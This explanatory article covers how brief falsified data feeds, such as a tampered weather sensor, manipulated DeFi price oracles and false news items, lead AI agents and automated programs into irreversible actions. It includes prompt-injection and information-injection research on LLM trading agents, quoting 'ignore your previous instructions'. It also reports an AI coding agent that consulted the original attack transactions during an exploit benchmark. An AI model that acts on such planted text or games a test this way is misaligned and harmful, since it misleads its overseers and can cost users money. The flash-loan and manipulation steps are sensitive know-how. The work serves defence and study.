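# Brief adversarial distortion of the data feeds that AI agents act on

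## What is a brief distortion of a data feed, and why can it do lasting harm?

An AI agent is a program that reads information, decides what to do and does it, often before any person has looked at what it read. A data feed is any outside source that the agent reads and acts on, such as search results, prices, news, sensor readings or system logs. A brief distortion is a deliberate falsification of a feed, lasting seconds, minutes or hours before someone corrects it or it lapses by itself. If the agent makes a payment or purchase because of the false data, that transaction may stand even after the feed is accurate again.

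A recent case of this kind involved a thermometer and, as far as anyone has reported, no AI. In April 2026 an automatic weather station run by Météo-France, the French national weather service, at Charles de Gaulle airport twice recorded a sudden rise in temperature in the evening. On 15 April the temperature had peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and was falling when the reading climbed from 16.9 to 21.9°C in twelve minutes, according to *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. *France investigates temperature spikes that led to big payouts on Polymarket*, a New York Times article in The Spokesman-Review, reports that the reading was back at its starting level about an hour after the climb began. Accounts of the first spike, on 6 April, put its peak anywhere between 21 and 22.5°C.

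Polymarket, a website where people bet on real events, settled its bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris by this one station. On 15 April a user staked $119 that the maximum would not be 18°C and made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). That is a return of about 180 to one, so the odds implied a chance of roughly half a percent. Nine days earlier another user had staked $735 on 21°C and won nearly $14,000, according to DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*. Bets for the two days totalled about $1.4 million, and each day's volume was more than double the usual amount for Paris temperatures that month.

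Météo-France suspects tampering and filed a complaint with the airport police, citing physical findings on one of its instruments and an analysis of the sensor data. The public prosecutor in Bobigny handled the case in April. On 4 May the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation into suspected tampering with weather sensors and assigned it to OFAC, the French office for combating cybercrime, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a notice from the French gambling regulator, ANJ. The notice does not name the airport, but Open's *Stangata su Polymarket, anche la Francia blocca la piattaforma di scommesse* (2026) does. Interfering with an automated data system carries up to seven years in prison and a fine of €300,000, according to Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026). Neither the prosecutor nor the press appears to have reported an arrest or a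 charge, and the cause of the spikes remains unconfirmed. On 16 July the regulator ordered French internet providers to block Polymarket, mainly for promoting illegal gambling, though the possibly rigged weather bets were among its concerns. Polymarket (2026) said on 22 July that it was in dialogue with the cybercrime unit, and on 21 August it petitioned against the block.

### Why minutes were enough

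A daily maximum is the largest of all the readings taken that day: M = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). After a high reading, later readings can raise M but can't lower it. The thermometer returned to about 16°C within the hour, but M stayed at 21.9°C. The spike of 15 April raised the day's maximum by 3.1°C but its mean by only about 0.1°C, if the temperature rose five degrees and fell back at roughly steady rates over an hour.

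The time of day also helped. By evening the natural afternoon peak has passed, so a bettor knows what the true maximum will probably be, and the odds against anything higher are very long. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose firm Sereno certifies weather data for insurers, told DL News he was struck by how precisely the anomaly fell within a bet's settlement window.

Other records keep extremes in the same way. Météo-France's climate sheet for the station, the *Fiche climatologique* (2026), lists the highest temperature recorded since 1974 for each calendar month, and its date. The April record is 28.6°C, from 2018. A false reading of 22°C is too low to enter that list, though it is about six degrees above the station's average April maximum. If a false 29°C were recorded in April, it would stay on the list until someone removed it.

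People noticed the first spike quickly. Hallali had set up alerts for extreme swings and got one on his phone on 6 April. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026), in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, report that members of Infoclimat, a French non-profit association of weather enthusiasts, flagged the same spike at around half past nine that evening. Yet nine days later Polymarket was still using the same station to settle the same kind of bet, and the second spike paid out too. Polymarket switched its Paris bets to a station at Le Bourget airport on 19 April and, according to Ta Nea, did not reverse the payouts. Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* (2026) likewise found no indication that anyone had to return winnings. The weak point was therefore the lack of any link between an alarm and the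 payout, rather than the speed of detection.

### The agent's loop and its four durations

Polymarket's settlement rule is about as simple as a system that acts on a feed can be. It reads a number and transfers money accordingly. AI agents run a longer version of the same loop of reading, deciding and acting. Many now use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers turn such a model into an agent by adding software that gives it tools. The model writes a request, such as a search query or an order to buy, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's text. The model then continues from there, often with another request. An agent buying the cheapest airline ticket might repeat this loop a dozen times before it pays. Unless its developers have added a check, the agent uses whatever a tool returns directly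 in its next decision.

Whether a brief distortion does lasting harm to such an agent depends on four durations:

- D, how long the distortion lasts;
- T, how often the agent reads, as the time between one reading and the next;
- A, how fast the agent acts, as the delay between a reading and the action that follows from it;
- U, how long after the action somebody can still undo it.

Suppose the agent reads the feed at time r and learns the truth at a later time c. Lasting harm requires that r fall inside the distortion window, which has length D, and that the false reading lead to an action that nobody can reverse once the truth is known, meaning that c is later than r + A + U. If the truth arrives before r + A, the agent can drop the plan. Between r + A and r + A + U, it can cancel or refund. After that, it can only correct the record.

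If an agent reads a feed once an hour and a six-minute distortion begins at a random time, the chance that a reading falls within the distortion is D/T = 6/60, or 10%. This figure applies more to accidental faults than to attacks, because an attacker may be able to choose the time. An attacker who knows that the agent reads on the hour can start the distortion a minute beforehand and affect every reading. Even a distortion lasting only a few seconds on either side of the reading would be enough. An attacker who doesn't know the schedule can make repeated attempts. After seven independent attempts at random times, the chance that at least one has coincided with a reading is 52% (1 − 0.9⁷).

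Reading more often makes an agent more likely to meet a distortion, but also lets it detect the error sooner. An agent that reads every five minutes is certain to meet a six-minute distortion, but it sees a true value again no more than ten minutes after its first false one. If it compares the new reading with the old one and can still cancel its order, no lasting harm follows. An agent that reads hourly meets the distortion far less often, but when it does, it relies on the false value for a full hour. Which agent is safer depends on A and U, that is, on how soon the action becomes final. The riskiest agent reads rarely, on a schedule others can guess, and acts at once in a way that nobody can undo.

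D has to be measured where the agent reads the data, which may not be where the distortion began. At the airport, the falsely high temperature lasted about an hour, but it permanently changed the daily maximum, which the bets depended on. The attacker, if there was one, therefore did not need to know when anyone would look. Any store between source and agent can prolong a distortion in this way, such as a cached web page, a log file, or a summary that an agent wrote for itself and reads again the next day.

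The same feed may also have users the attacker never considered. Hallali told The Straits Times that pilots and air traffic controllers use the airport's readings for take-offs, landings and the choice of runway. His firm certifies the data there for parametric insurance, which pays out when a measurement crosses a set value, without requiring proof of loss. Each of these uses has its own A and U. An insurer can in principle recover a payout made on bad data, but no one can undo a take-off.

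### False evidence, planted instructions and other neighbours

The best-known attack on what agents read is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or e-mail and the agent obeys them as if they came from its user. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. In information injection, the attacker plants false evidence instead of instructions, and the agent draws the wrong conclusion while still pursuing its user's goal.

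*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) illustrates the difference between a planted instruction and a false claim with two notices that a ticket seller might put on a website. Both offer a flight for £100. One tells the reader to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper, which is a planted instruction. The other contains no command, but promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. If the promise is honest, the flight ends up costing £10. An agent looking for the cheapest ticket ought to take that offer. If the seller is lying, the agent loses its user's money by doing its job properly.

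Defences against prompt injection therefore help little here. Software that searches documents for hidden commands finds none in the second notice, and the wording of a claim generally doesn't show whether it is true. Developers can't solve the problem by making the agent harder to persuade, because an agent that learns nothing from what it reads is useless. Schlichtkrull argues that the agent has to look for outside evidence. He also tested nineteen language models on sixty invented cases in which a search had returned a misleading document, and asked each model whether to include the document in a summary for the user. Without any protection, the models passed on between 61.7% and 98.3% of the documents, none of which needed to contain a command. These were models from 2025, and passing on a misleading document is a less serious failure than spending money because of it.

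How long a falsehood lasts does not depend on whether it is a command or a claim. An attacker can plant instructions for five minutes or leave false evidence online for years. A brief distortion is usually an information injection that lasts a short time, and its short duration distinguishes it from two other problems. Poisoning training data corrupts the examples from which developers build a model, so the error ends up inside the model and checking the source again does not remove it. Lasting misinformation sits outside the model, but an agent that waits an hour and looks again finds the same false claim. Waiting can work against a brief distortion, though choosing how long to wait, and whether to average readings in the meantime, involves trade-offs.

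Accidental faults, such as broken sensors and data suppliers' typing errors, are harder to tell apart from attacks. A failing thermometer and a heated one can produce the same readings. After the first spike in Paris, theories on the Infoclimat forum included user error, and commenters turned to the betting only after the second. A check can stop an agent on a strange reading without identifying the cause. The one-in-ten calculation applies to faults because they occur at random moments, but not to attacks, because an attacker picks the moment when the agent reads and the value that makes it act.

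### Who can distort a feed

Sorting attackers by what they control is useful because their control largely determines how long they can maintain a falsehood and how many sources they can falsify at once.

A public account is the easiest kind of access for an attacker to get. Anyone can publish a false claim in a web page, a review or a product listing, though a search engine may not return it to an agent. The claim stays up until a moderator or a competitor acts against it. A careful agent could take into account that the claim's source has no established reputation.

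An attacker with physical access to a sensor can distort an official reading, though usually in only one place. According to Engadget, the thermometer at Charles de Gaulle could be reached from a public road, and the most common theory is that somebody warmed it with a portable device. Hallali told DL News that weather stations are built to measure the atmosphere and "not to resist deliberate interference". If the theory is right, the thermometer correctly measured the air around it, so proof that the reading came from the genuine station and was not altered in transit would not have exposed the tampering. It was exposed by comparison with neighbouring stations, because the attacker could not be at all of them. As early as 1871, the New York Times described speculators who blocked the pipes of rain gauges to win bets on rainfall, as the historian Jamie Pietruska recounts in The Philadelphia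 Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather*.

An attacker who takes over a trusted source can use its reputation to spread false statements until the owner notices and regains control. In 2013, a single false post from the Associated Press's hijacked Twitter account sank US share prices for a few minutes. People can also try to corrupt a source's information without taking it over. Pietruska describes gamblers in the 1920s who offered US weather officials bribes of up to $1,000 to falsify the hourly temperatures that newspapers printed. In St. Louis, others altered the figures while messenger boys carried them to the newspaper offices, and the Weather Bureau asked editors to refuse any report with erasures on it. More recently, The Straits Times reported an Israeli journalist's claim that Polymarket users had pressured him to change a story about missile strikes.

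An attacker with enough capital can move the price in a small market by buying or selling there. Every recorded trade is real, so, as with the warmed thermometer, nobody has forged the measurement. The distortion lasts until the attacker's money runs out or other traders push the price back, which may take seconds. But many automated financial programs get asset prices from a component called a price oracle, and if the oracle reads the price during those seconds, it reports the distorted price as the current one.

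## How are price feeds distorted for seconds or minutes?

Lending programs on blockchains offer the best record of brief price distortions, because anyone can look up which price a program used and what it did next. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, and a lending program on it takes deposits, makes loans and closes bad ones by fixed rules, without staff.

A borrower first deposits collateral worth more than the loan. The program then tracks the loan with a ratio, the health factor:

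H = (amount of collateral × price × liquidation threshold) / debt

The liquidation threshold is the share of the collateral's value that counts toward covering the debt. *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees* (2026) explains that a loan automatically becomes eligible for liquidation if H falls below 1. Anyone may then repay part of the debt in exchange for collateral, usually at a discount. Suppose the collateral for a $12,000 debt is ten ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, worth $2,000 each. With a threshold of 80%, $16,000 of the collateral's value counts, so H is 16,000/12,000, or 1.33, and the loan can't be liquidated unless ether falls below $1,500.

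The lending program keeps its own records of the amount of collateral and the debt, and gets only the collateral's price from outside. If that price is too high, the program lends more than it can recover. If it is too low, the program lets strangers take the collateral of borrowers whose loans were sound. Many of those strangers run bots that check every loan continuously.

### Where the price comes from

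The simplest price source is a trading pool on the same blockchain. The pool holds two assets, and the ratio between its reserves implies a price that any other program can read instantly. This removes the need for someone to report the price, but a trader with enough money can change the ratio and therefore the price.

A program can instead use the price on one exchange. This is natural for a company that runs an exchange and also lends to its customers, since it already has the data. The price is only as reliable as the trading on that exchange.

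The third source is a committee of reporters. Each member collects prices outside the blockchain and submits a figure, and the oracle combines the figures, usually by taking the median. The public page for one feed from Chainlink, a widely used supplier, is *wrsETH / rsETH Exchange Rate*. It lists the operators by name, the minimum number of responses and a deviation threshold of 0.5%. The oracle publishes a new figure when the price has moved by more than this threshold, or when a fixed interval, the heartbeat, has passed since the last update.

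*Signals and Spoils* (2026) gives the settings and activity of the feeds involved in liquidations at Aave, a large lending program, during the market crash of 10 October 2025. The feed for ether had 31 reporters, a threshold of 0.5% and a heartbeat of one hour. It updated 122 times that day. The heartbeat accounts for at most 24 of those updates, so price movements triggered at least 98. A committee feed therefore updates more often in a crash than in a calm market. If enough of its reporters pick up a false price jump, that jump also triggers an update.

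Lenders have a commercial reason to prefer fast price sources. According to *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees*, a lender that uses off-chain or time-averaged prices usually has to demand more collateral for the same loan, because those prices may be out of date.

### Moving the price in a pool

Many pools follow a simple rule. If the pool holds x units of one asset and y of another, every trade must leave their product unchanged:

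x · y = k

The price of the first asset in terms of the second is y/x. Take a pool with 1,000 ether and 2,000,000 dollars, and ignore fees. Then k is 2 billion, and the pool's price is 2,000,000/1,000, or $2,000 per ether. A trader spends $2,000,000 on ether. The pool now has 4,000,000 dollars, so it must keep 2,000,000,000/4,000,000 = 500 ether, and the trader receives the other 500. The new price is 4,000,000/500, or $8,000 per ether. The trader paid $4,000 per ether on average, and the pool's price is now twice that, though ether is still worth $2,000 everywhere else.

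Doubling the dollars quadrupled the price because the purchase also halved the ether. In general, to multiply the price by m, a buyer has to add y(√m − 1) dollars. In this pool, it takes about $828,000 to double the price and about $98,000 to raise it by 10%. The same change in a pool ten times as large takes ten times as much, which is why thinly traded tokens are the easiest to distort.

The trader has paid $2,000,000 for ether worth half as much, but can get the money back if nobody else trades in the meantime. Without fees, selling the 500 ether back to the pool returns exactly $2,000,000 and brings the price back to $2,000. If the pool charged 0.3% on each trade, buying and selling back would cost about $6,000. The main risk is that other holders of ether, who all want to sell at $8,000, sell to the pool first and take the dollars that the trader hoped to recover.

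A flash loan removes both that risk and the need for $2,000,000. A blockchain transaction can contain many steps. Either all of them take effect or none do, and no other trader can act between them. A lender can therefore lend millions without collateral, provided the borrower repays within the same transaction. If the repayment fails, the whole transaction is cancelled, including the loan.

A second lender might take its price from the pool and lend up to 75% of the collateral's value. At $2,000 per ether, it should lend at most $150,000 against 100 ether. If the request arrives while the pool's price is $8,000, its program values the same ether at $800,000 and lends up to $600,000. By the end of the transaction, the price is back at $2,000, and the lender holds $200,000 of collateral for a $600,000 debt that nobody has any reason to repay. It has lost $400,000 even though it followed its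 rules.

Here D, the length of the distortion, is too short for any clock on the blockchain to measure. T, the time between readings, offers no protection either, because the lender reads the price whenever somebody asks for a loan, so the attacker chooses when that happens. The latest price reflects such a trade in full, while an average over a past window would barely change.

Trading fees make these attacks less attractive. *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees* models liquidators who can move a price within a single block, which is a batch of transactions added to a blockchain together. In the model, fees reduce the liquidators' profit, and fees above a critical level turn it into a loss. That level is only a result from a model, and $6,000 in fees will not deter an attacker who stands to gain $400,000.

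### An early case: Mango Markets

An attacker can also distort a price over minutes with his own money. In October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform on the Solana blockchain. He held a large position there whose value depended on the price of MNGO, the platform's own token. He then bought large amounts of MNGO on the exchanges that the platform's oracle used to set its price. The price rose more than tenfold in under an hour, and he borrowed other assets against his paper profit. When MNGO fell back, that profit disappeared, but he had already taken the borrowed assets. He later returned about $67 million in a deal with the platform's token holders.

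A New York jury convicted Eisenberg of fraud and market manipulation in 2024. In May 2025 the trial judge overturned the verdict, partly because prosecutors had not shown that he made a false statement to the platform. The oracle had correctly reported the price of real trades, but that price was a wrong estimate of the token's value.

### One exchange out of line: USDe on Binance

The crash of 10 October 2025 began after President Trump announced new tariffs at 20:50 UTC. Within about 24 hours, exchanges and lending programs had closed more than $19 billion of positions that traders held with borrowed money, according to Galaxy's *Crypto’s Most Violent Flash Crash Yet*. USDe, a token designed to trade at one dollar, was among the hardest-hit assets on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. It briefly fell below $0.66 there, according to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation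 following Friday's depegs, covering user losses*. It stayed at a dollar on most other venues, and its issuer, Ethena, kept redeeming it. Two other tokens, WBETH and BNSOL, also fell far below the value of the assets they represent on Binance. WBETH, which represents ether that its owner has locked up to earn rewards, dropped to about $430 while ether itself cost more than $3,000.

Binance accepted all three tokens as collateral and valued them largely by their prices on its own exchange. It therefore closed positions whose collateral was worth much more elsewhere. Binance later acknowledged, in a review summarized by the exchange MEXC, that its price index had given too much weight to its own order books.

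Such a gap normally closes fast, because traders buy the token where it is cheaper and sell it where it is more expensive. The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?* cites rough estimates that holders sold between $60 million and $90 million of USDe on Binance. It also quotes Haseeb Qureshi, managing partner of the crypto investment firm Dragonfly, who said that professional traders could not move their holdings because the exchange's connections, deposits and withdrawals were failing. He blamed the exchange, saying that "good liquidation mechanisms don't trigger on flash crashes." Binance's own timeline partly supports his account of the transfer problems, which it dates from 21:18 to 21:51 UTC, with the price deviations lasting from 21:36 to 22:15.

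People dispute whether anyone caused the gap on purpose. The newsletter Forward Guidance pointed out that Binance had announced only days before that it would stop pricing WBETH and BNSOL from its own spot market. Anyone who read the announcement knew of the weakness and had a motive to exploit it before it disappeared, but that isn't evidence that anyone did.

Binance has rejected the suspicion mainly because of the timing. Its *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* places the market's low point at 21:20 to 21:21 UTC, a quarter of an hour before the severe deviations, and the later review found that about 75% of the day's liquidations came before those deviations. In January 2026 Changpeng Zhao, the exchange's founder, called the accusation that it was responsible for the crash "far-fetched", according to Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao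 Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026). The timings are good evidence that the three tokens did not start the crash, but somebody could still have used the crash to push the tokens down afterwards. None of these accounts identifies a seller who set out to do so, and panic selling on an exchange with failing connections could have produced the same prices.

The customers got much of their money back. Binance paid $283 million to those whose collateral had lost value between 21:36 and 22:16 UTC, or who had verified losses on related transfers and redemptions. Bloomberg later reported that Binance had offered customers and businesses around $600 million in compensation. A company with customer records and enough cash can reimburse people for a wrong liquidation days later, which a program on a blockchain generally can't do.

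### Waiting for a wrong price

On the same day, falling prices also affected Moonwell, a lending program on Base and two other blockchains. According to a Moonwell proposal hosted by Alea Research, prices differed so widely between venues that an attacker could put up flash-loaned assets as collateral and borrow three volatile tokens that the oracle had mispriced. This left Moonwell with about $1.7 million of bad debt (loans that nobody will repay). The proposal was to cover the loss from Moonwell's reserves.

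On 4 November 2025, the Chainlink feed that Moonwell used made a more extreme error. It priced one wrsETH, a token worth roughly as much as one ether, at about 1.65 million ether, or $5.8 billion. An attacker began borrowing against wrsETH within 30 seconds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*. The security firm CertiK, quoted by the news site Yellow, found that the attacker had repeatedly deposited about 0.02 wrsETH and borrowed more than 20 wstETH, another token tied to ether. At the false price, 0.02 wrsETH counted as 33,000 ether, so the collateral requirement no longer limited the borrowing. The attacker gained about 295 ether, or roughly $1 million, and Moonwell was left with $3.7 million of bad debt.

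The attacker seems to have found this false price rather than created it. Rekt's *Moonwell*, an anonymous and polemical account, links it to a disturbance in trading of the token underlying wrsETH, caused by a theft from another program, Balancer, a day earlier. Rekt also relays a claim that the same person was behind both incidents and had scanned Moonwell continuously in between. If so, programs of this kind can't rely on a short accidental fault going unnoticed, because someone who watches the feed constantly can make the program act on the fault while it lasts.

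### A token priced at $1.12

Moonwell's next failure involved no attack on the feed at all. On 15 February 2026, at 18:01 UTC, an update to its price oracles took effect. One of them covered cbETH, a token worth about 1.12 ether because it accumulates rewards. To get a dollar price, the oracle has to multiply two numbers:

1.12 ether per cbETH × about $1,960 per ether ≈ $2,200 per cbETH

The new configuration left out the second number, so the oracle reported $1.12. This cut the value of all cbETH collateral in the health-factor formula by 99.9% in one step.

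Liquidation bots acted within the same block, according to Rekt, which draws on Moonwell's statements. They took 1,096 cbETH in total, repaying about a dollar of debt for each. That collateral was worth about $2.4 million at the true price and about $1,230 at the false one. The borrowers lost their collateral and still owed nearly all of their debt. A smaller group of users borrowed cbETH itself, because a few dollars of collateral was now enough. Moonwell was left with $1.78 million of bad debt across eleven assets, including $1.03 million in cbETH.

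Anthias Labs, Moonwell's risk manager, noticed the error within four minutes and cut the limit on borrowing cbETH to almost nothing. That stopped new borrowing of the token but not the liquidations. To correct the oracle, Moonwell needed a vote and a timelock (a compulsory delay between approving a change and executing it), which together took five days. Timelocks protect users from hasty or malicious changes, but this one delayed the repair while the liquidations that did the damage could go through immediately. Rekt is inconsistent about how much collateral the bots had taken after four minutes and how much they took later.

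The faulty update listed an AI coding model, Claude Opus 4.6, as a co-author. A second AI tool reviewed it, people approved it, and 99.1% of the votes were in favour. Headlines about AI-written code made the origin of the error seem clearer than it is. Mikko Ohtamaa, a developer who examined the change afterwards, thought the authorship mattered less than a missing test. Neither the test suite nor the live program compared the reported price with a plausible range, and even a very loose range would have excluded $1.12.

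Such a range would not catch every costly error. Miller (2026), in *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations*, reports that Aave's oracle priced wstETH only 2.85% too low in March 2026, which led to about $26 million of liquidations. An error of that size exposes any loan with a health factor below about 1.03 to liquidation. Borrowers who had borrowed almost as much as the rules allowed were therefore vulnerable to a mistake that looks like an ordinary day's price movement.

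### Can an AI agent build such an attack?

The people behind these exploits needed to understand both the code and the finances of their targets. In *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, Park and Gleason tested whether a non-expert could hand that work to an AI agent. Both work at a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They collected twenty past cases of price manipulation on Ethereum and gave each vulnerable program to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.4. They counted an attempt as successful if the agent's attack made more than $100 on a copy of the blockchain.

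The agent succeeded in ten of twenty cases on the first run. Park and Gleason then found that it had looked up transactions from after the test date, including the original attacks. When they blocked this access, it succeeded in two. With only twenty cases, two successes are consistent with a true rate between about 1% and 32%.

Park and Gleason next gave the agent written guidance drawn from the same twenty incidents, and it succeeded in fourteen of them. They meant this figure as a ceiling, showing what the agent could do when someone had already analysed the type of attack for it. They leave open whether the guidance would help with programs outside the set.

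In every failed case, the agent correctly identified the weakness but couldn't turn it into a profit. Sometimes it had the right plan and dropped it because it underestimated the gain. The agent originally had to make $10,000, and it often gave up on cases where the real attackers had made more than $1 million. When Park and Gleason lowered the required profit to $100, it persisted longer and succeeded more often. Some failures may therefore reflect poor profit estimates, which a better prompt or a stronger model could fix. After the experiments, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with reportedly strong exploit skills, and Park and Gleason planned to repeat the test once they had access. The result is already more useful to defenders, because they only need to find a price dependence to repair it.

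### One reading, at once, for good

The programs in these cases got their prices from different sources, but all of them treated the latest reading as correct. Even a feed with many reporters delivers a single number, and Moonwell's program did not check that number against a second source or the feed's previous value. The programs also acted within a transaction, a block or half a minute, and on the blockchains nobody could reverse the action. According to MEXC's summary, Moonwell plans to use treasury funds and future revenue to compensate the 181 borrowers who lost cbETH, because the bots' owners keep what they took. With A and U both close to zero, noticing the error after four minutes could limit further losses and settle who would pay for the earlier ones, but it could not undo them.

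## How do trading agents react to a single false news item?

False news moved share prices long before language models traded on it. On 25 August 2000, a former employee of a press-release service sent out a forged announcement that the chief executive of Emulex, a maker of computer-networking equipment, had resigned and that the company would restate its earnings. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, put the loss in market value at $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. Nasdaq halted trading, and the share price recovered most of its loss the same day. The forger had bet that the price would fall and made money when it did.

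On 23 April 2013 the Syrian Electronic Army, a group of hackers who supported the Syrian government, took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes (Wang and Saxena, 2026, *Fake News, Real Crashes*). The index recovered within minutes of the denial.

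The third case pushed prices up. On 7 April 2025, social media accounts and then financial television carried a headline that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in his new tariffs. The S&P 500 went from a loss of more than 4% to a gain of more than 3% within minutes. The White House called the headline fake news, and most of the gain was gone within about half an hour. The headline may have come from a garbled account of an interview rather than a deliberate plant. Two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause, which produced an almost identical headline, and the index rose 9.5% that day.

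Prices recovered in the first two cases, and the jump after the tariff headline reversed, but the trades stood. Anyone who sold Emulex near the bottom or bought near the top on the tariff headline took a loss.

### Brokers that let agents trade

In 2026 Robinhood, a US broker for private investors, began a trial service that lets customers connect other companies' AI agents to their accounts. It had reported more than 150,000 such accounts by September, according to Wang and Saxena. Interactive Brokers and Public.com have also introduced agents, although Interactive Brokers advertises its version as "controlled by the client". The number of accounts doesn't show how much money the agents manage or how many of them act on news.

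Some of these agents are slow. TradingAgents, one of the academic designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed, takes more than four minutes per decision. If it had read the Associated Press post the moment it appeared, it would have sold after the three-minute fall, to people who were already buying back.

### The reference agent

The most detailed measurements come from Wang and Saxena, both at Texas A&M University. They tested the weakest attacker they could define, someone who can only post in public and doesn't know which model the agent runs or what its instructions are.

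The reference agent is 130 lines of code around one call to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. For each stock, it receives the latest prices, a set of technical indicators, its cash, its current position and a block of news. It is instructed to follow the trend, leaning towards buying when the price is above its 20-day and 50-day averages and towards selling when the price is below both. It answers with buy, sell or hold, a number of shares, and the prices at which to take a profit or cut a loss. It is not instructed to check who published a news item or whether anyone else has reported it.

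The study covered 15 US stocks and about 10,000 decisions. For each stock, Wang and Saxena first recorded the benign decision, which is what the agent does with its ordinary feed and with the model's randomness switched off. They then added one text and ran the agent again, usually ten times. An attack succeeded if the action or the number of shares differed from the benign decision:

attack success rate = runs with a changed decision / all runs

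The changed decision did not have to be the one the attacker wanted. The model had a little randomness in the repeated runs, which alone could have changed some answers. To check this, the researchers ran the agent 150 times with the ordinary feed and found no changes.

### False facts against planted instructions

The main comparison sets 25 pieces of false information against 20 planted instructions of the "ignore your previous instructions" kind.

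| Text added to the feed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| A false fact, such as the chief executive's arrest | 79% |
| A panel of false technical indicators | 65% |
| Several invented sources that agree | 62% |
| A few selected facts, with a request to consider only those | 53% |
| Vague claims about the mood among traders | 51% |
| **All false information** | **62%** |
| **All planted instructions** | **14%** |

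Wang and Saxena attribute the gap to the agent's task. Under its trading rules, the agent is supposed to use information such as a report of an arrest, whereas a command to drop those rules conflicts with them. The strongest type of planted instruction, written to appear specially authorized, reached 23%, less than half the figure for vague talk about mood.

The comparison between planted instructions and false information has two flaws, but correcting either one barely changes the gap. A quarter of the planted instructions tried to misuse the agent's tools, and this agent has none. Excluding those instructions raises the figure for instructions from 14% to 16%. The request to consider only selected facts was counted as false information, but it is also partly an instruction. Excluding the cases with that request raises the figure for false information to 64%.

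For Apple, false information changed the agent's decision in 74% of runs and planted instructions never did, so the agent must have been reacting to what the added paragraph said and not just to its presence. For Amazon, even planted instructions succeeded in 52% of runs. The agent seems to have been so close to a different decision on Amazon that many different texts could change it.

### What the agent was about to do

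The choice of stock affected the success rate more than the kind of text did. Success rates for false information ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon. Part of this spread comes from what the agent would have decided without the false information. It would have chosen to hold (make no trade) on ten of the stocks and to buy the other five. False information changed 68% of the hold decisions and 48% of the buy decisions.

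The panel of false indicators shows the largest difference, with 91% success against an agent about to hold and 12% against one about to buy. Wang and Saxena suggest that a false panel can create a trade where the agent planned none but can't prevent a purchase that the real indicators support. A simpler explanation is that the panel favoured buying, so an agent already about to buy would still buy, which the study counts as a failed attack. On three of the five stocks the agent would have bought, the success rate was exactly 40.0%, as it would be if ten of the 25 texts always worked and the other fifteen never did.

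False facts changed 69% of hold decisions and all buy decisions. But the success measure is also flawed for bad news. The agent owned no shares in these runs, and its instructions describe selling only as a way to close a position. When it read about an arrest and switched from hold to sell, the switch counted as a success, even though an account that can't sell short has nothing to sell. In a separate test, the agent did own shares, but it already chose to sell them without the false news. Bad news therefore couldn't register as a change, and the success rate was 0%. Wang and Saxena acknowledge that this result does not show resistance.

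In a second set of 990 runs, which used 22 texts modelled on real market events, 87% of the changed decisions moved in the direction the text suggested. Most of the rest were planned purchases that the agent dropped after bad news, which an attacker would presumably welcome too. The direction was close to random only when the text was vague talk about mood.

False good news also succeeded more often than false bad news in this set. A false report of strong earnings succeeded in 71% of runs, and one of weak earnings in 22%. A rumour about export controls succeeded in 87%, but one about an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, succeeded in only 29%. This pattern would be expected of an agent with no shares, since it can buy on good news but can do little about bad news.

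The agent's risk setting also had a large effect. In a test on five stocks, the attack's average success rate was 70% in aggressive mode and 28% in conservative mode. In conservative mode, the rate fell to zero on the three stocks the agent would otherwise have held, but was still 70% on the two it was about to buy.

### Does the wording matter more than the claim?

Two false news items, each about 30 words long, changed the decision on every stock in every run. In one, the chief executive had been arrested overnight. In the other, the finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflating revenue. Wang and Saxena treat the 15 stocks as the real sample because the ten runs on each stock are nearly identical. With a sample of 15, the true success rate could be as low as 78%. Replacing "this company" with the company's name made no difference.

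Wang and Saxena then edited the arrest report to find out which parts made it effective. Removing the mention of federal investigators or a trading halt, or removing urgent phrases such as "breaking" and "this morning", cut the success rate from 100% to 0%. Adding a hedge such as "unconfirmed reports suggest" to the texts reduced it by 60 to 80%. They conclude that the agent responds more to signs of credibility than to the claim itself.

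That conclusion rests on very little evidence. The drop to zero comes from one text about one stock, and the five runs per edit had almost no randomness between them, so they are closer to one observation than to five. A trading halt is also a fairly alarming event in itself, not just a sign that the news is credible. In the two researchers' other paper, newer models mostly sold after seeing a headline that named no source. A study of AI forecasters that the researchers cite found no effect from the claimed publisher. The edits show that a few words can reverse this agent's decision, but not that an attacker needs to name a source.

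In other tests in the same paper, a false item about a different company changed the agent's decision only 7% of the time, so the agent was at least matching news to the right stock. Adding as many as 240 other headlines to the feed did not weaken the attack on the three stocks tested. But those headlines were general market commentary recycled from a list of twelve, and none of them contradicted the false claim.

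### Other models, and the effect of a label

GPT-4o-mini was already old when the study appeared, so the results for the other models are more relevant today. Wang and Saxena replayed five of the strongest texts on five stocks. The average success rate was 65% for GPT-4o-mini, 44% for the larger GPT-4o and 45% for GPT-5, a 2025 model that reasons at length before answering.

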